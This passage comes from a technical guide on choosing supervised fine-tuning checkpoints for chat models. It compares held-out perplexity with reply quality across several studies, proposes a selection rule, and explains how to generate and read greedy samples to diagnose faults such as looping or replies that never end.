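Disagreement among the demonstrators also limits accuracy on their tokens. In the "Sure" and "Certainly" example, the best possible accuracy is 50%, because any model that always chooses one word will differ from half the demonstrators. Accuracy and loss both measure agreement with the demonstrators, but loss also depends on the model's confidence.

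### What teacher forcing leaves out

With teacher forcing, the model always continues from the demonstrator's words rather than its own. Suppose a demonstration multiplies 17 by 6 to get 102, then subtracts 2 to get 100. At the first result, the model gives 112 a probability of 0.55 and 102 a probability of 0.45. The measurement records a loss of 0.80 nats and continues from 102, after which 100 is easy to predict. In its own greedy reply, the model writes 112. It then either corrects the mistake or carries on to 110, and the held-out loss doesn't measure which it would do.

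Small errors can add up over a reply. A model with a 99% chance of choosing an acceptable token at each step has a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without a mistake. Its success rate is usually higher than that, because many mistakes are harmless and models can correct some of the others. Teacher-forced scores don't measure how much higher, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

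Cao and colleagues gave base models from four families the openings of Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions, and let each model continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss per token on human text stayed roughly level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the next-token probabilities on the models' own text kept rising, which earlier research had linked to less coherent writing. Larger models were hardly better on prose, although they did improve on code. The paper cites a theoretical result that if a model has a divergence of ε, its entropy at step t can differ from its loss by as much as ε + √(εt), so a small divergence per token allows a large drift over a long reply.

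Those experiments used base models and random samples. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers the entropy of generated text, and that in the largest models it became too low. Text with too little entropy tends to be repetitive, so a chat model may fail differently from a base model. Held-out loss would also miss this problem if it appears only after the model has started to repeat itself.

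In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's record of training runs, Verma (2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Teacher-forced accuracy is the share of next tokens that a model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding text. Free-generation accuracy is the share of whole answers that it gets right on its own, which Verma warns is often much lower. On a task from the CLEVR test set, counting the objects in a picture, one model's free-generation accuracy rose from about 78% before reinforcement learning (RL) to 100% after about 127 steps. Verma describes this as RL closing the gap between continuing a correct answer and producing one. RL could do this because the model already got many answers right on its own.

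In a separate warm-up on a few hundred worked solutions, Verma's training loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 (a perplexity of 3.62 to 1.36), and teacher-forced accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. The 78% came from the counting run, so subtracting it from 93.3% wouldn't measure the gap. A developer needs both accuracies for the same checkpoint on the same problems. Verma's checks for a healthy warm-up include a falling loss and some correct answers in free generation.

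### Reading the loss curve

Held-out loss usually falls steeply at the start of the warm-up. Much of this early drop tends to come from learning features shared by every demonstration, such as the markup, the usual length of a reply and the way it opens. A base model starts without these conventions, so its loss can fall a great deal before its answers get better.

Verma takes a plateau in loss and token accuracy as a sign that the model has learned the form of the task and that further warm-up would help little. This is a reasonable rule for stopping, but a plateau does not show that the loss has reached the entropy. Loss also levels off when the learning rate becomes too small to change the weights much, or when the model has little left to learn from the training data. A short run with a higher learning rate or new demonstrations can help distinguish these cases, because if the held-out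 loss falls further, it had not yet reached the entropy.

If training continues over the same demonstrations, the held-out loss often starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. This overfitting may not make the model worse, though many developers assume it does. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly study another type of language model, but they also trained an ordinary next-token model with 1 billion parameters on 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens of text. As it overfitted, its loss on the right answers to multiple-choice questions rose, but its average loss on the wrong answers rose faster, so the gap between them kept widening.

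A multiple-choice test marks the model correct if the right answer has the lowest loss. For example, the loss might rise from 2.0 to 2.6 nats on the right answer and from 2.5 to 3.5 on the closest wrong one. The right answer is now less probable, but its lead has grown from 0.5 to 0.9 nats. Greedy replies also depend on relative probabilities, because the model writes the most probable token at each step.

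Ni and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a plausible cause. A model that sees the same text many times may assign too much probability to certain continuations, so the loss is very high when another writer chooses a different one. They also suggest that this does little harm to generated text when the tokens concerned are not essential to the task. Their experiment didn't isolate overconfidence from other causes, and it used pretraining data rather than conversations. They found that performance could eventually decline too, usually much later than the loss began to rise.

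A developer can check for overconfidence by plotting token accuracy and the average entropy of the model's predictions alongside the loss on the same held-out tokens. If the loss rises while accuracy holds steady and entropy falls, overconfidence is the likely explanation. Most of the increase in loss should then come from a small share of tokens to which the model assigned very low probabilities. If accuracy falls too, the model's top predictions match the demonstrators' tokens less often, which is a better reason to return to an earlier checkpoint.

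Changing the temperature gives a more direct test. Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident but leaves the ranking of its tokens unchanged, so every greedy reply stays the same. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 changes 99% and 1% to about 91% and 9%, which reduces the expected loss from 2.31 to 1.24.

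The developer can apply this to a rising curve by calculating the held-out loss of an early and a late checkpoint at several temperatures and comparing the lowest loss of each. If the late checkpoint is no worse at its best temperature, most of the rise came from excess confidence. The late checkpoint may still be worse for random sampling or RL, which both depend on the range of replies a model is likely to write. Some researchers train far past the point of lowest held-out loss to improve greedy text, a practice known as hyperfitting.

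### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing two models' perplexities is fair when both predict the same dialogues with the same template, loss mask and tokenizer. Checkpoints from one run meet these conditions, as do runs that differ only in learning rate or number of passes through the data. A lower held-out loss then shows, subject to sampling uncertainty, that a checkpoint predicts the demonstrators better. Finding out whether it also gives better replies requires experiments.

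Comparisons between training datasets need more care, because the held-out dialogues may resemble one dataset more than the other. Ni and colleagues trained models on web text of low, medium and high quality. Better text improved the benchmark results, but the medium-quality run had the lowest validation loss, which they attribute to overconfidence. The validation text came from another web collection, so it may also have been closer to the medium-quality data. When two models are fine-tuned on demonstrations from different groups of writers, testing both on held-out replies from each group shows whether one model has lower perplexity only on replies in its own writers' style.

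The base model's loss helps to check the measurement, but a warm-up checkpoint's improvement over that loss is a poor measure of how much the replies have improved, because part of the gain comes from learning the template and conventions. Ni and colleagues mainly study diffusion language models, whose perplexities are not directly comparable with those of ordinary chat models because diffusion models fill in hidden tokens in any order and train on a bound on the loss, not on the left-to-right loss.

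Perplexity is most likely to mislead when you compare a warm-up model with the same model after RL. The text, template, mask and tokenizer can all be identical, but RL trains the model toward high-scoring replies, whether or not the demonstrators would have written them.

The RL objective with a KL penalty shows how large the effect could be. The model that maximises this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to the warm-up model's probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the demonstrators write two replies equally often, the warm-up model gives each 50%, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the preferred reply becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the other, and the expected loss on the choice rises from 0.69 to 2.51 nats. If the reward model is right, the replies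 have improved even though the perplexity is much worse. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

Cao and colleagues found a change of this kind in released models, where the instruction-tuned versions had lower entropy and higher loss on human-written text than their base versions. Developers often train such models with both demonstrations and RL, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the change. It also used articles, stories and code rather than chat replies.

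After RL, held-out loss is still useful as a measure of diversity. Cao and colleagues use loss on human text this way, because a model can have a low loss only if it gives reasonable probability to most of what people write. A large rise in loss during RL suggests that the model has become much less likely to answer in some of the ways the demonstrators did. Whether those ways were worth keeping can only be judged by reading the replies.

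## Does the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity give the best replies?

The checkpoint with the lowest perplexity often doesn't give the best replies, particularly when the candidates were trained for different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data). Perplexity on held-out dialogue tends to reach its minimum after one or two epochs, while later checkpoints often do as well or better in human ratings, reward model scores and task scores. Perplexity is a better guide when the candidates were trained for the same number of epochs and differ in other settings, such as the learning rate.

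Some of the studies below report loss and others perplexity, but the two put checkpoints in the same order.

### The case for perplexity

The best-known evidence in favour of perplexity comes from Meena, a Google chatbot. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained a network with up to 2.6 billion parameters solely to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They then compared the perplexity of several versions with human ratings of their conversation.

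The raters had 100 conversations with each version about anything they liked, which gave at least 700 rated replies per version. For each reply, they marked whether it made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of the percentages of replies marked sensible and specific. Including specificity stops a dull chatbot from scoring well. In a separate test with fixed prompts, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% on sensibleness and zero on specificity.

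Perplexity explained 93% of the variation in SSA between versions. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lower perplexity alone might bring a chatbot up to the human score.

This strong correlation doesn't carry over easily to choosing a warm-up checkpoint. Google trained the versions of Meena from scratch, so they probably differed a lot in general ability, and a more able model tends to have lower perplexity and give better replies. Checkpoints from one warm-up share a base model and differ mainly in how closely they fit the demonstrations.

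Even for Meena, perplexity didn't measure everything that affected the quality of the replies. The developers raised SSA from 72% to 79% by adding a filter and tuning how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities, neither of which affects perplexity.

### Early results against it

Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that perplexity was a poor way to choose between epochs when training InstructGPT. Their supervised models, trained for 16 epochs, overfitted on validation loss after the first, but further training improved both reward model scores and human preference ratings. They therefore selected the supervised model by its reward score on the validation set. A team doing its first warm-up usually can't copy this method because it doesn't have a reward model yet.

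Zhou and colleagues reported a similar result in *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 demonstrations. As training continued, the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites rose, but so did the quality of its replies, as graded by ChatGPT. They chose a checkpoint by hand rather than by perplexity, picking from between the fifth and tenth epochs with a development set of 50 prompts.

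### When loss ranks models well

The recent evidence most favourable to loss comes from Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four customer tasks. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples, and the runs differed in learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per weight adjustment). Some runs adjusted all the weights, while others used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

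This produced 224 models. GPT-5.5 graded each model's replies to 200 test prompts using criteria agreed with the customer, and O'Neill and colleagues measured each model's loss on the same 200 conversations. They left out four models whose replies often failed to end. Within each combination of base model and training method, models with lower loss tended to get better grades. The Spearman rank correlations between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that ranking the models from lowest to highest loss also ranked them from best to worst grade.

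The correlation was weakest for Qwen with all its weights trained. On two of the four tasks, these runs had very similar losses, and the correlation was close to zero. So even in good conditions, a loss difference of a few thousandths of a nat may not help identify which model writes better replies.

Baseten made the training data by having a model draft a reply, an evaluator explain what was wrong with it, and the model revise it until it passed. The drafts had to meet the same customer evaluation that later graded the fine-tuned models. Every demonstration was therefore a good reply by the grading criteria, and a model that predicted the demonstrations better could be expected to get better grades. An ordinary warm-up set also contains some mediocre replies, and a model lowers its loss by predicting those well too.

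Loss was much less useful for comparing model families. O'Neill and colleagues also tested nine base models before fine-tuning. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but got worse grades. The two families use different tokenizers, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. Within each family, lower loss was still associated with better grades on every task, although there were only three Llama models.

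### When the number of epochs varies

The same Baseten study found a different pattern when O'Neill and colleagues trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs on the same 5,000 examples. Held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose in every case, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. But the judge's grades for the trained task held steady or rose through eight epochs.

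Those grades alone give no reason to stop at two epochs, but O'Neill and colleagues also ran IFEval, which gives a model instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. In about half the cases, the IFEval score fell as the number of epochs increased. The steepest fall they describe was for Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on a customer support task, from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The model still did the customer support task well but had become much worse at following other instructions.

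Here the checkpoint with the lowest loss was probably the better general chat model, although held-out loss doesn't measure general instruction-following. In another test on the support task, O'Neill and colleagues trained one model for eight epochs at a constant learning rate and compared it with one whose learning rate gradually decreased. Their losses were almost identical, at 0.13 and 0.14, but their IFEval scores were 0.15 and 0.39. This was a single comparison, but it shows that two models can predict held-out demonstrations equally well and differ greatly in how well they follow instructions unlike those in the training data.

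Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because a program can check the final answers. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B for ten epochs on 100,000 worked solutions and compared two ways of choosing a checkpoint. Validation perplexity was lowest at the second epoch, while validation accuracy, the share of held-out problems the model solved, was highest at the ninth or tenth. The table gives the average accuracy of each choice on two tests similar to the training data and on six less similar ones. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that initializes the added weights differently.

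| Training method | Chosen by | Epoch | Similar tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Perplexity | 2 | 51.70% | 70.56% |
| LoRA | Accuracy | 9 | 53.00% | 67.88% |
| PiSSA | Perplexity | 2 | 48.45% | 65.46% |
| PiSSA | Accuracy | 10 | 51.40% | 65.52% |

Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy rather than perplexity gained 1.3 to 3 percentage points on the similar tests. On the less similar tests, it lost 2.7 points with LoRA and made almost no difference with PiSSA. The first epoch was best on those tests for both methods, so even the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity came slightly later than the one that generalised best. The best checkpoint therefore depends on how closely users' questions will resemble the training data.

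Ruan and colleagues found another weakness in a late checkpoint from the LoRA run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten. When they added a short, harmless opening to the prompt, such as a sentence about working through the problem together, the later checkpoint did worse than the earlier one. Averaged over four such openings, its accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 74.1% for the earlier checkpoint.

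The gap between perplexity and quality also appears in open-ended replies, which are closer to ordinary chat. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 10,000 general demonstrations and tested it with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model, here GPT-4o, compares each reply with another model's reply to the same prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons won after a statistical correction for reply length.

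| Epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.67 | 2.90 | 2.95 | 3.23 | 6.67 | 12.65 | 21.88 |
| Win rate (%) | 0.21 | 5.93 | 7.60 | 10.27 | 11.61 | 10.08 | 10.77 |

The first epoch had the lowest perplexity, but its win rate was about half that of the sixth. Most of the improvement in win rate came by the third epoch, when perplexity was only slightly above its minimum. Perplexity later rose from 3.23 to 21.88 while the win rate barely changed, so neither low nor high perplexity was a good guide to the quality of the replies.

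### How much a developer loses by choosing on loss

These experiments show that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity can go wrong. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied how much the choice matters and whether another rule does better. They used 75 completed training runs on mathematics and commonsense questions, saving a checkpoint every 25 steps. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints were 3.5 percentage points apart in accuracy.

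Keeping the final checkpoint of these models, instead of the one with the lowest held-out loss, would have improved accuracy by 0.76 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32).

Chang and colleagues also tried choosing by generated accuracy. They generated greedy answers to the validation questions with each checkpoint and selected the checkpoint with the most correct answers. To test the choice fairly, they measured accuracy on separate questions. The table shows differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets, when each rule used all the available validation questions.

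| Runs | Loss against final checkpoint | Generated accuracy against final checkpoint | Generated accuracy against loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.71 (+0.25 to +1.22) |
| Commonsense (12) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) | +1.05 (+0.47 to +1.39) |
| GSM8K with more validation questions (12) | −0.10 (−0.97 to +1.36) | +0.35 (−0.36 to +1.34) | +0.45 (−0.10 to +1.00) |

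Choosing checkpoints by generated accuracy clearly beat choosing them by loss in the first two groups, but it had no clear advantage over keeping the final checkpoint in any group. The commonsense result is stronger evidence because Chang and colleagues fixed their method before training those models. In the GSM8K group, the intervals are too wide to show that any rule was better than another. That group reused training runs and covered only four combinations of model and settings, so it doesn't contradict the other results. It is still a reason not to assume that the 0.7-point drop applies everywhere.

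The results also differed between set-ups, which the averages don't show. Chang and colleagues grouped the 60 mathematics runs into 19 combinations of model, data and training method. Choosing a checkpoint by generated accuracy did better than using the final checkpoint in nine combinations and worse in ten.

They also tested a rule that needs no correct answers. For each question, they found the most common answer among the checkpoints, then selected the checkpoint that gave these answers most often. This rule performed about as well as generated accuracy, beating loss by 0.85 points in mathematics and 1.08 in commonsense, and it too had no clear advantage over the final checkpoint. The method works for questions with short answers that a program can match. Two chat replies can give the same advice in different words, so a developer would need some way to decide when they agree.

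### Why loss and reply quality disagree

One possible cause is that the held-out dialogues differ from the replies the developer wants. LIMA's held-out examples all came from Stack Exchange, which was only one source of its training data. A model could get worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers while getting better at other kinds of reply.

A coding experiment by Ruan and colleagues shows that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity can be a mistake. They fine-tuned a model on one collection of programming examples and measured its perplexity on the reference solutions to HumanEval, a separate set of problems. Perplexity rose from 1.66 before fine-tuning to 1.82 after two epochs and 4.08 after ten, while the share of problems solved rose from 38% to 47% and then 51%. Of the checkpoints they list, the model before fine-tuning had the lowest perplexity. Perplexity probably rose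 because the model had learned to write correct programs in a different style from the reference solutions.

But mismatch can't be the whole explanation. In the Baseten experiments, the held-out examples came from the same source as the training data, and the loss still began to rise after about two epochs. Ruan and colleagues found that perplexity rose on both GSM8K and held-out problems from the training collection, but more on GSM8K. Mismatch seems to increase an existing disagreement between perplexity and reply quality.

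Even a well-matched held-out set contains only situations that the demonstrators reached. This matters most for agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a search engine. If an agent makes a poor search, its next step depends on results that may never occur in a demonstration. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests a remedy in which a stronger model, the teacher, takes over partway through the weaker model's attempts. The weaker model then trains on these continuations along with full demonstrations.

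On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, training on continuations of at most two steps gave accuracy 0.5 points higher than that of the best model trained on full demonstrations alone, and the teacher cost 20% less to run. On a set of command-line tasks, continuations of up to three steps gave a gain of 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 10.4. These results suggest that performance depends partly on how a model handles its own mistakes, which held-out loss on complete demonstrations doesn't measure. The experiments compare training data, so they don't show which checkpoint a developer should pick.

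Overconfidence probably accounts for much of the rise in loss over many epochs. Ruan and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The error rose from 0.145 after three epochs to 0.204 after ten, when most answers had a confidence above 0.9.

Overconfidence would also explain why loss worked better in the one-epoch Baseten runs. Those models saw each demonstration only once, so they had less chance to overfit to its exact wording. None of these experiments isolates overconfidence as the cause, though, so the loss is worth recalculating at several temperatures to estimate how much overconfidence contributes.

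Perhaps the judges are wrong instead. Reward models and judge models may score long or polished replies higher, and further training could teach a model to write that way without making it more helpful. The AlpacaEval results alone make length an unlikely explanation, because the win rate roughly doubled after the correction for length. That correction doesn't remove a bias toward style, such as confident wording or neat formatting.

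The results in mathematics and programming are harder to attribute to a judge's bias, because a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Accuracy on these tasks still held steady or rose while perplexity increased. Bias may exaggerate the benefit of extra epochs in chat, but perplexity and quality can disagree without it. The falling IFEval scores suggest a related problem. If all 200 prompts come from the trained task, even a fair judge won't detect that the model has got worse at other tasks.

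Small development sets add noise to any choice based on generated replies. Suppose two checkpoints differ on 10% of questions, in the sense that one is right and the other wrong. If their true accuracies are close, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(0.10/n), where n is the number of questions:

| Questions | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 300 | 1.8 |
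| 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 |

A true difference of one point is only twice the standard error with 4,000 questions. With 50 prompts, as in LIMA, a developer can notice a serious fault or a large improvement, but has little chance of ranking two similar checkpoints correctly.

Noise also makes the best-scoring checkpoint look better than it is. Chang and colleagues split their test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 on the other, so nearly all of its apparent gain came from luck on particular questions.

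The accuracy of generated answers is a better guide for choosing a checkpoint when it is measured on more questions. In mathematics, when Chang and colleagues increased the validation set from 32 questions to about 300, the checkpoints they selected were 0.32 points more accurate on average. In the commonsense runs, increasing the set from 32 to 1,024 questions improved accuracy by 0.87 points.

For the mathematics runs, the same increase in held-out examples barely improved selection by loss. The selected checkpoint was 0.75 points worse than the final one with 32 examples and 0.70 points worse with the full set. Loss is fairly precise even on small samples, because every token contributes to it. The poor selections here came mainly from a consistent bias toward less accurate checkpoints, which a larger held-out set can't correct.

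### A selection rule and its cost

The following rule uses loss where it works best and compares generated replies to make the final choice. It selects for reply quality, so it may not pick the checkpoint that does best after RL.

1. Fix a small number of epochs before comparing other settings. Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four, and O'Neill and colleagues about two. If more good demonstrations are available, use them before adding epochs. In the Baseten experiments, replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 different ones lowered the held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.
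2. Choose the learning rate and batch size by held-out loss, with the same base model, data and number of epochs. Treat runs with nearly equal losses as tied.
3. Take the final checkpoint of the best run as the default, unless its loss has risen sharply. When O'Neill and colleagues used a constant learning rate that was too high, the final loss was 1.7 to 5.0 nats above the lowest loss in the run. A jump of that size calls for a lower learning rate and a new run.
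4. Generate greedy replies from the default, the checkpoint with the lowest loss and perhaps one between them. Use several hundred prompts like those the model will receive, and score the replies with a program where possible. Otherwise, have people or a judge model compare them without knowing which checkpoint wrote which.
5. Replace the default only if another checkpoint is better by more than the uncertainty, and confirm the result on prompts that played no part in the choice.
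6. Test the remaining candidates on instructions and tasks outside the training data. If they are level on the main prompts, choose the one that does better here.

Ruan and colleagues propose a simpler version, taking the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity stays within a certain range. This guards against choosing the late checkpoints that did well on familiar problems and badly on others. They don't say how wide the range should be, so a developer would have to set it by testing on unfamiliar tasks.

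Another option is to average the weights of an early and a late checkpoint instead of choosing between them. Ruan and colleagues averaged the third and tenth epochs of their LoRA run. The merged model solved 78.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 75.6% and 76.4% for the originals. Its average on the six less similar tests was 61.4%, compared with 60.2% and 58.1%. Merging needs no further training, but these figures come from one base model trained on mathematics, so a merged model should go through the same tests as any other candidate.

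Most of the rule takes little time to follow when a program can score the replies. For example, three checkpoints that each answer 1,000 prompts with 300-token replies generate 900,000 tokens. Software that produces 2,000 tokens a second across many prompts at once finishes in seven and a half minutes. Storage needs are also modest. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so ten full checkpoints need about 160 gigabytes.

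Human comparisons take much longer. If people prefer one checkpoint's replies 55% of the time, a developer needs about 400 comparisons before that preference is two standard errors away from an even split. At two minutes each, this takes more than 13 hours, and confirming the result on new prompts takes just as long. A team that doesn't have time for this would usually do better to keep the final checkpoint of a short, stable run than to choose one based on a few dozen replies.

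## How to produce and read greedy samples

Developers generate greedy samples for a fixed set of prompts, read them for faults such as replies that never end, and count the faults to compare checkpoints. Unlike held-out perplexity, this check makes the model continue from its own output.

### Greedy decoding

The software builds a greedy sample in four steps:

1. Format the conversation with the chat template and add the marker that opens an assistant turn.
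2. Run the model to get a probability for every possible next token.
3. Append the token with the highest probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model produces the end-of-turn token or the reply reaches a length limit.

If x is the formatted conversation, token t of the reply is

y_t = argmax_w p(w | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

where argmax_w means the token w for which the probability is highest. Many programs call this setting "temperature 0", because random sampling approaches it as the temperature falls to zero.

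A greedy sample isn't always the most probable full reply. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "No" 0.4. If the best continuation after "Yes" has a probability of 0.5 and the best one after "No" has 0.9, the full replies have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.36. Greedy decoding still chooses "Yes" because it compares only the probabilities of the next word.

Greedy decoding suits a first look because it removes the randomness of sampling. If a checkpoint has an 80% chance of ending each random sample properly, the share measured from one sample for each of 40 prompts has a standard error of about six percentage points from sampling alone. Greedy samples don't have this variation, so if a reply changes between two checkpoints, the likely reason is that the model changed.

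A very small change in the model can change a greedy sample. If training shifts the probabilities of two candidate words from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the sample switches words, and everything after that point may differ. A changed reply is worth reading, but the change alone isn't evidence that the model has got better or worse.

A fault in a greedy sample deserves more attention than the same fault in one random sample. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, while a random sample may contain an improbable token that the model would rarely produce again.

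### The prompt pool

The prompt pool should cover the main kinds of request the model will receive, including some that tend to expose faults. Ten prompts of each kind below make a pool of 60.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | Which planet is closest to the sun? | A direct answer that stops |
| Long task | Write a two-page guide to repotting a houseplant | Structure, loops, a proper ending |
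| Multi-turn chat | "Make it shorter", after two earlier exchanges | Use of the earlier turns |
| System instruction | Reply only in French | Whether the model still follows it when the user writes in English |
| Request to refuse | Write an email that impersonates a bank to get passwords | A clear refusal |
| Harmless request that sounds risky | How do I kill a frozen process on Linux? | A normal answer |

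The last two kinds belong together because a model that refuses everything does well on harmful requests, and only the harmless ones reveal that it refuses too much. Ten prompts of each kind can expose an obvious fault but are too few to estimate the rate of harmful replies.

For multi-turn prompts, the simplest approach is to take the earlier turns from held-out dialogue, so that every checkpoint responds to the same conversation. This doesn't test how the model continues from its own earlier replies. A few conversations in which it writes every assistant turn will cover this, but they are harder to compare across checkpoints because their contexts soon differ.

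None of the prompts should appear in the training data, and a search for shared runs of words will find most copies. They can also leak into training indirectly, when a developer sees a bad reply and adds demonstrations to fix it. The next checkpoint may then handle that prompt well without handling similar ones any better. A second pool of prompts that nobody reads until the end guards against this.

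The developer should also run the base model on the pool once, with the same template and settings. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) notes that base models often repeat themselves or extend the user's input instead of answering it. Lambert gives an example from the base version of Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush, then went on to other politicians, an executive order, gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

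Comparing the checkpoint's samples with the base model's helps locate a fault. If both models loop on a prompt, fine-tuning has failed to remove a problem the base model already had. If only the checkpoint loops, the cause is more likely to be in the demonstrations or the training settings.

### Generation settings

The aim at this stage is to expose faults, so the developer should turn off every feature that hides them:

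- Switch sampling off or set the temperature to 0.
- Turn off the repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less probable. It can break up loops that the model would otherwise fall into. In most software, a value of 1 means no penalty.
- Remove any minimum length, because it stops the model from ending a reply early, and any stop strings, which end a reply when certain text appears. A stop string that matches the user's marker would hide a model that writes the user's next message.
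- Set the length limit well above the longest reply the prompts call for, such as 2,048 tokens. Some software has had a default as low as 20 tokens, prompt included, which cuts off almost everything.
- Leave special tokens visible. Most software removes them from the displayed text, and without them a reply that ended properly can look the same as one that hit the limit.

Setting all of these explicitly is safest. Hugging Face's Transformers library decodes greedily by default, according to the *Transformers documentation*, but a model often comes with a file of generation settings that can change this. Serving software may read this file too. Modular, for example, describes a system that uses the developer's values first, then the model's, then the software's defaults. A developer who sets only the temperature could therefore get a repetition penalty from the model's file without noticing.

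For each reply, the developer should save the token IDs, the reason generation stopped, and the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each step. The same record should include the settings and software versions.

### What improvement looks like

Lambert's example script trains the 1-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on a set of demonstrations called No Robots. The script prints replies to fixed prompts every 50 training steps, and comes with an exercise that shows the change from text predictor to chat model.

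At step 0, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops with the correct token. Lambert calls this the sanity check for instruction tuning. He doesn't give counts, so the exercise is more useful for showing what normal progress looks like than for predicting when larger models will reach each stage.

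In a second exercise, the reader repeats the run with learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, keeping everything else fixed. The reader looks for the rate that first produces clean answers and the rate that leads to overfitting, when the model writes what Lambert calls "template-shaped slop". These replies have the right markup and a plausible shape but little content, so a script that only checks the format would pass them.

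Reading samples throughout training also shows when a fault began. If replies ended cleanly at step 200 but looped at step 400, the developer can look at what happened between those checkpoints. A fault present in the first samples that never improved is more likely to come from the template, the loss mask or the generation settings.

### From symptom to cause

Most visible faults have several possible causes, some of them in the software that generates or displays the reply. It is quicker to rule out the software causes before changing the training.

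| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on into the user's turn | The model hasn't learned the end-of-turn token, or the software doesn't stop at it | Look for the token in the raw output. If it is there, correct the generation settings; if not, check the training labels |
| Echoes the prompt | The software returns the prompt with the reply, the loss mask includes user messages, or the warm-up was too short | Remove the input tokens and look again, then read the scored tokens of a training example |
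| Loops | Greedy decoding itself, too little training, or unstable training | Draw random samples for the same prompts, and read greedy samples from earlier and later checkpoints |
| Stops early | A low length limit, a stop string that matches ordinary text, or demonstrations that end abruptly | Check why generation stopped. If the model produced the end-of-turn token, read the endings of some demonstrations |
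| Opens the same way everywhere | The demonstrations share an opening, or the model has overfitted | Count the openings in the demonstrations and in an earlier checkpoint's replies |
| Shows broken markup | The template differs from the one in training, or the tokenizer splits special markers into ordinary text | Compare the token IDs of a formatted prompt with those of a training example |

An echoed prompt often doesn't indicate a problem with the model. In Hugging Face's example of a fine-tuned model answering a question about the capital of France, the returned text contains the whole formatted prompt followed by the answer, but the model generated only the answer.

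Loops can come from the training software as well as the data. Wang and colleagues used the VERL library for RL but did the supervised warm-up in another library, OpenRLHF, because VERL's warm-up module was unstable and led to repetitive replies. They don't report the cause. If the demonstrations and settings look right, a short run in a second library is a reasonable way to check the software.

Broken markup often comes from adding special tokens by hand. TRL has a function that copies a chat template from one model to another. According to Hugging Face, it also adds the missing tokens to the tokenizer, sets the same end token in the tokenizer and the model, and enlarges the model's embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token. A developer who copies only the template text can miss any of these steps. With LoRA, the usual settings also leave the embeddings unchanged, so a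 new token may keep its untrained starting values.

### Why some models never stop

When a reply never ends, it is often because the training code masked the end-of-turn token, which is also used for padding. The same mistake affects perplexity.

Suppose token 2 marks the end of a reply and also serves as padding. A reply of three tokens, filled out to six positions, might be

41, 87, 19, 2, 2, 2

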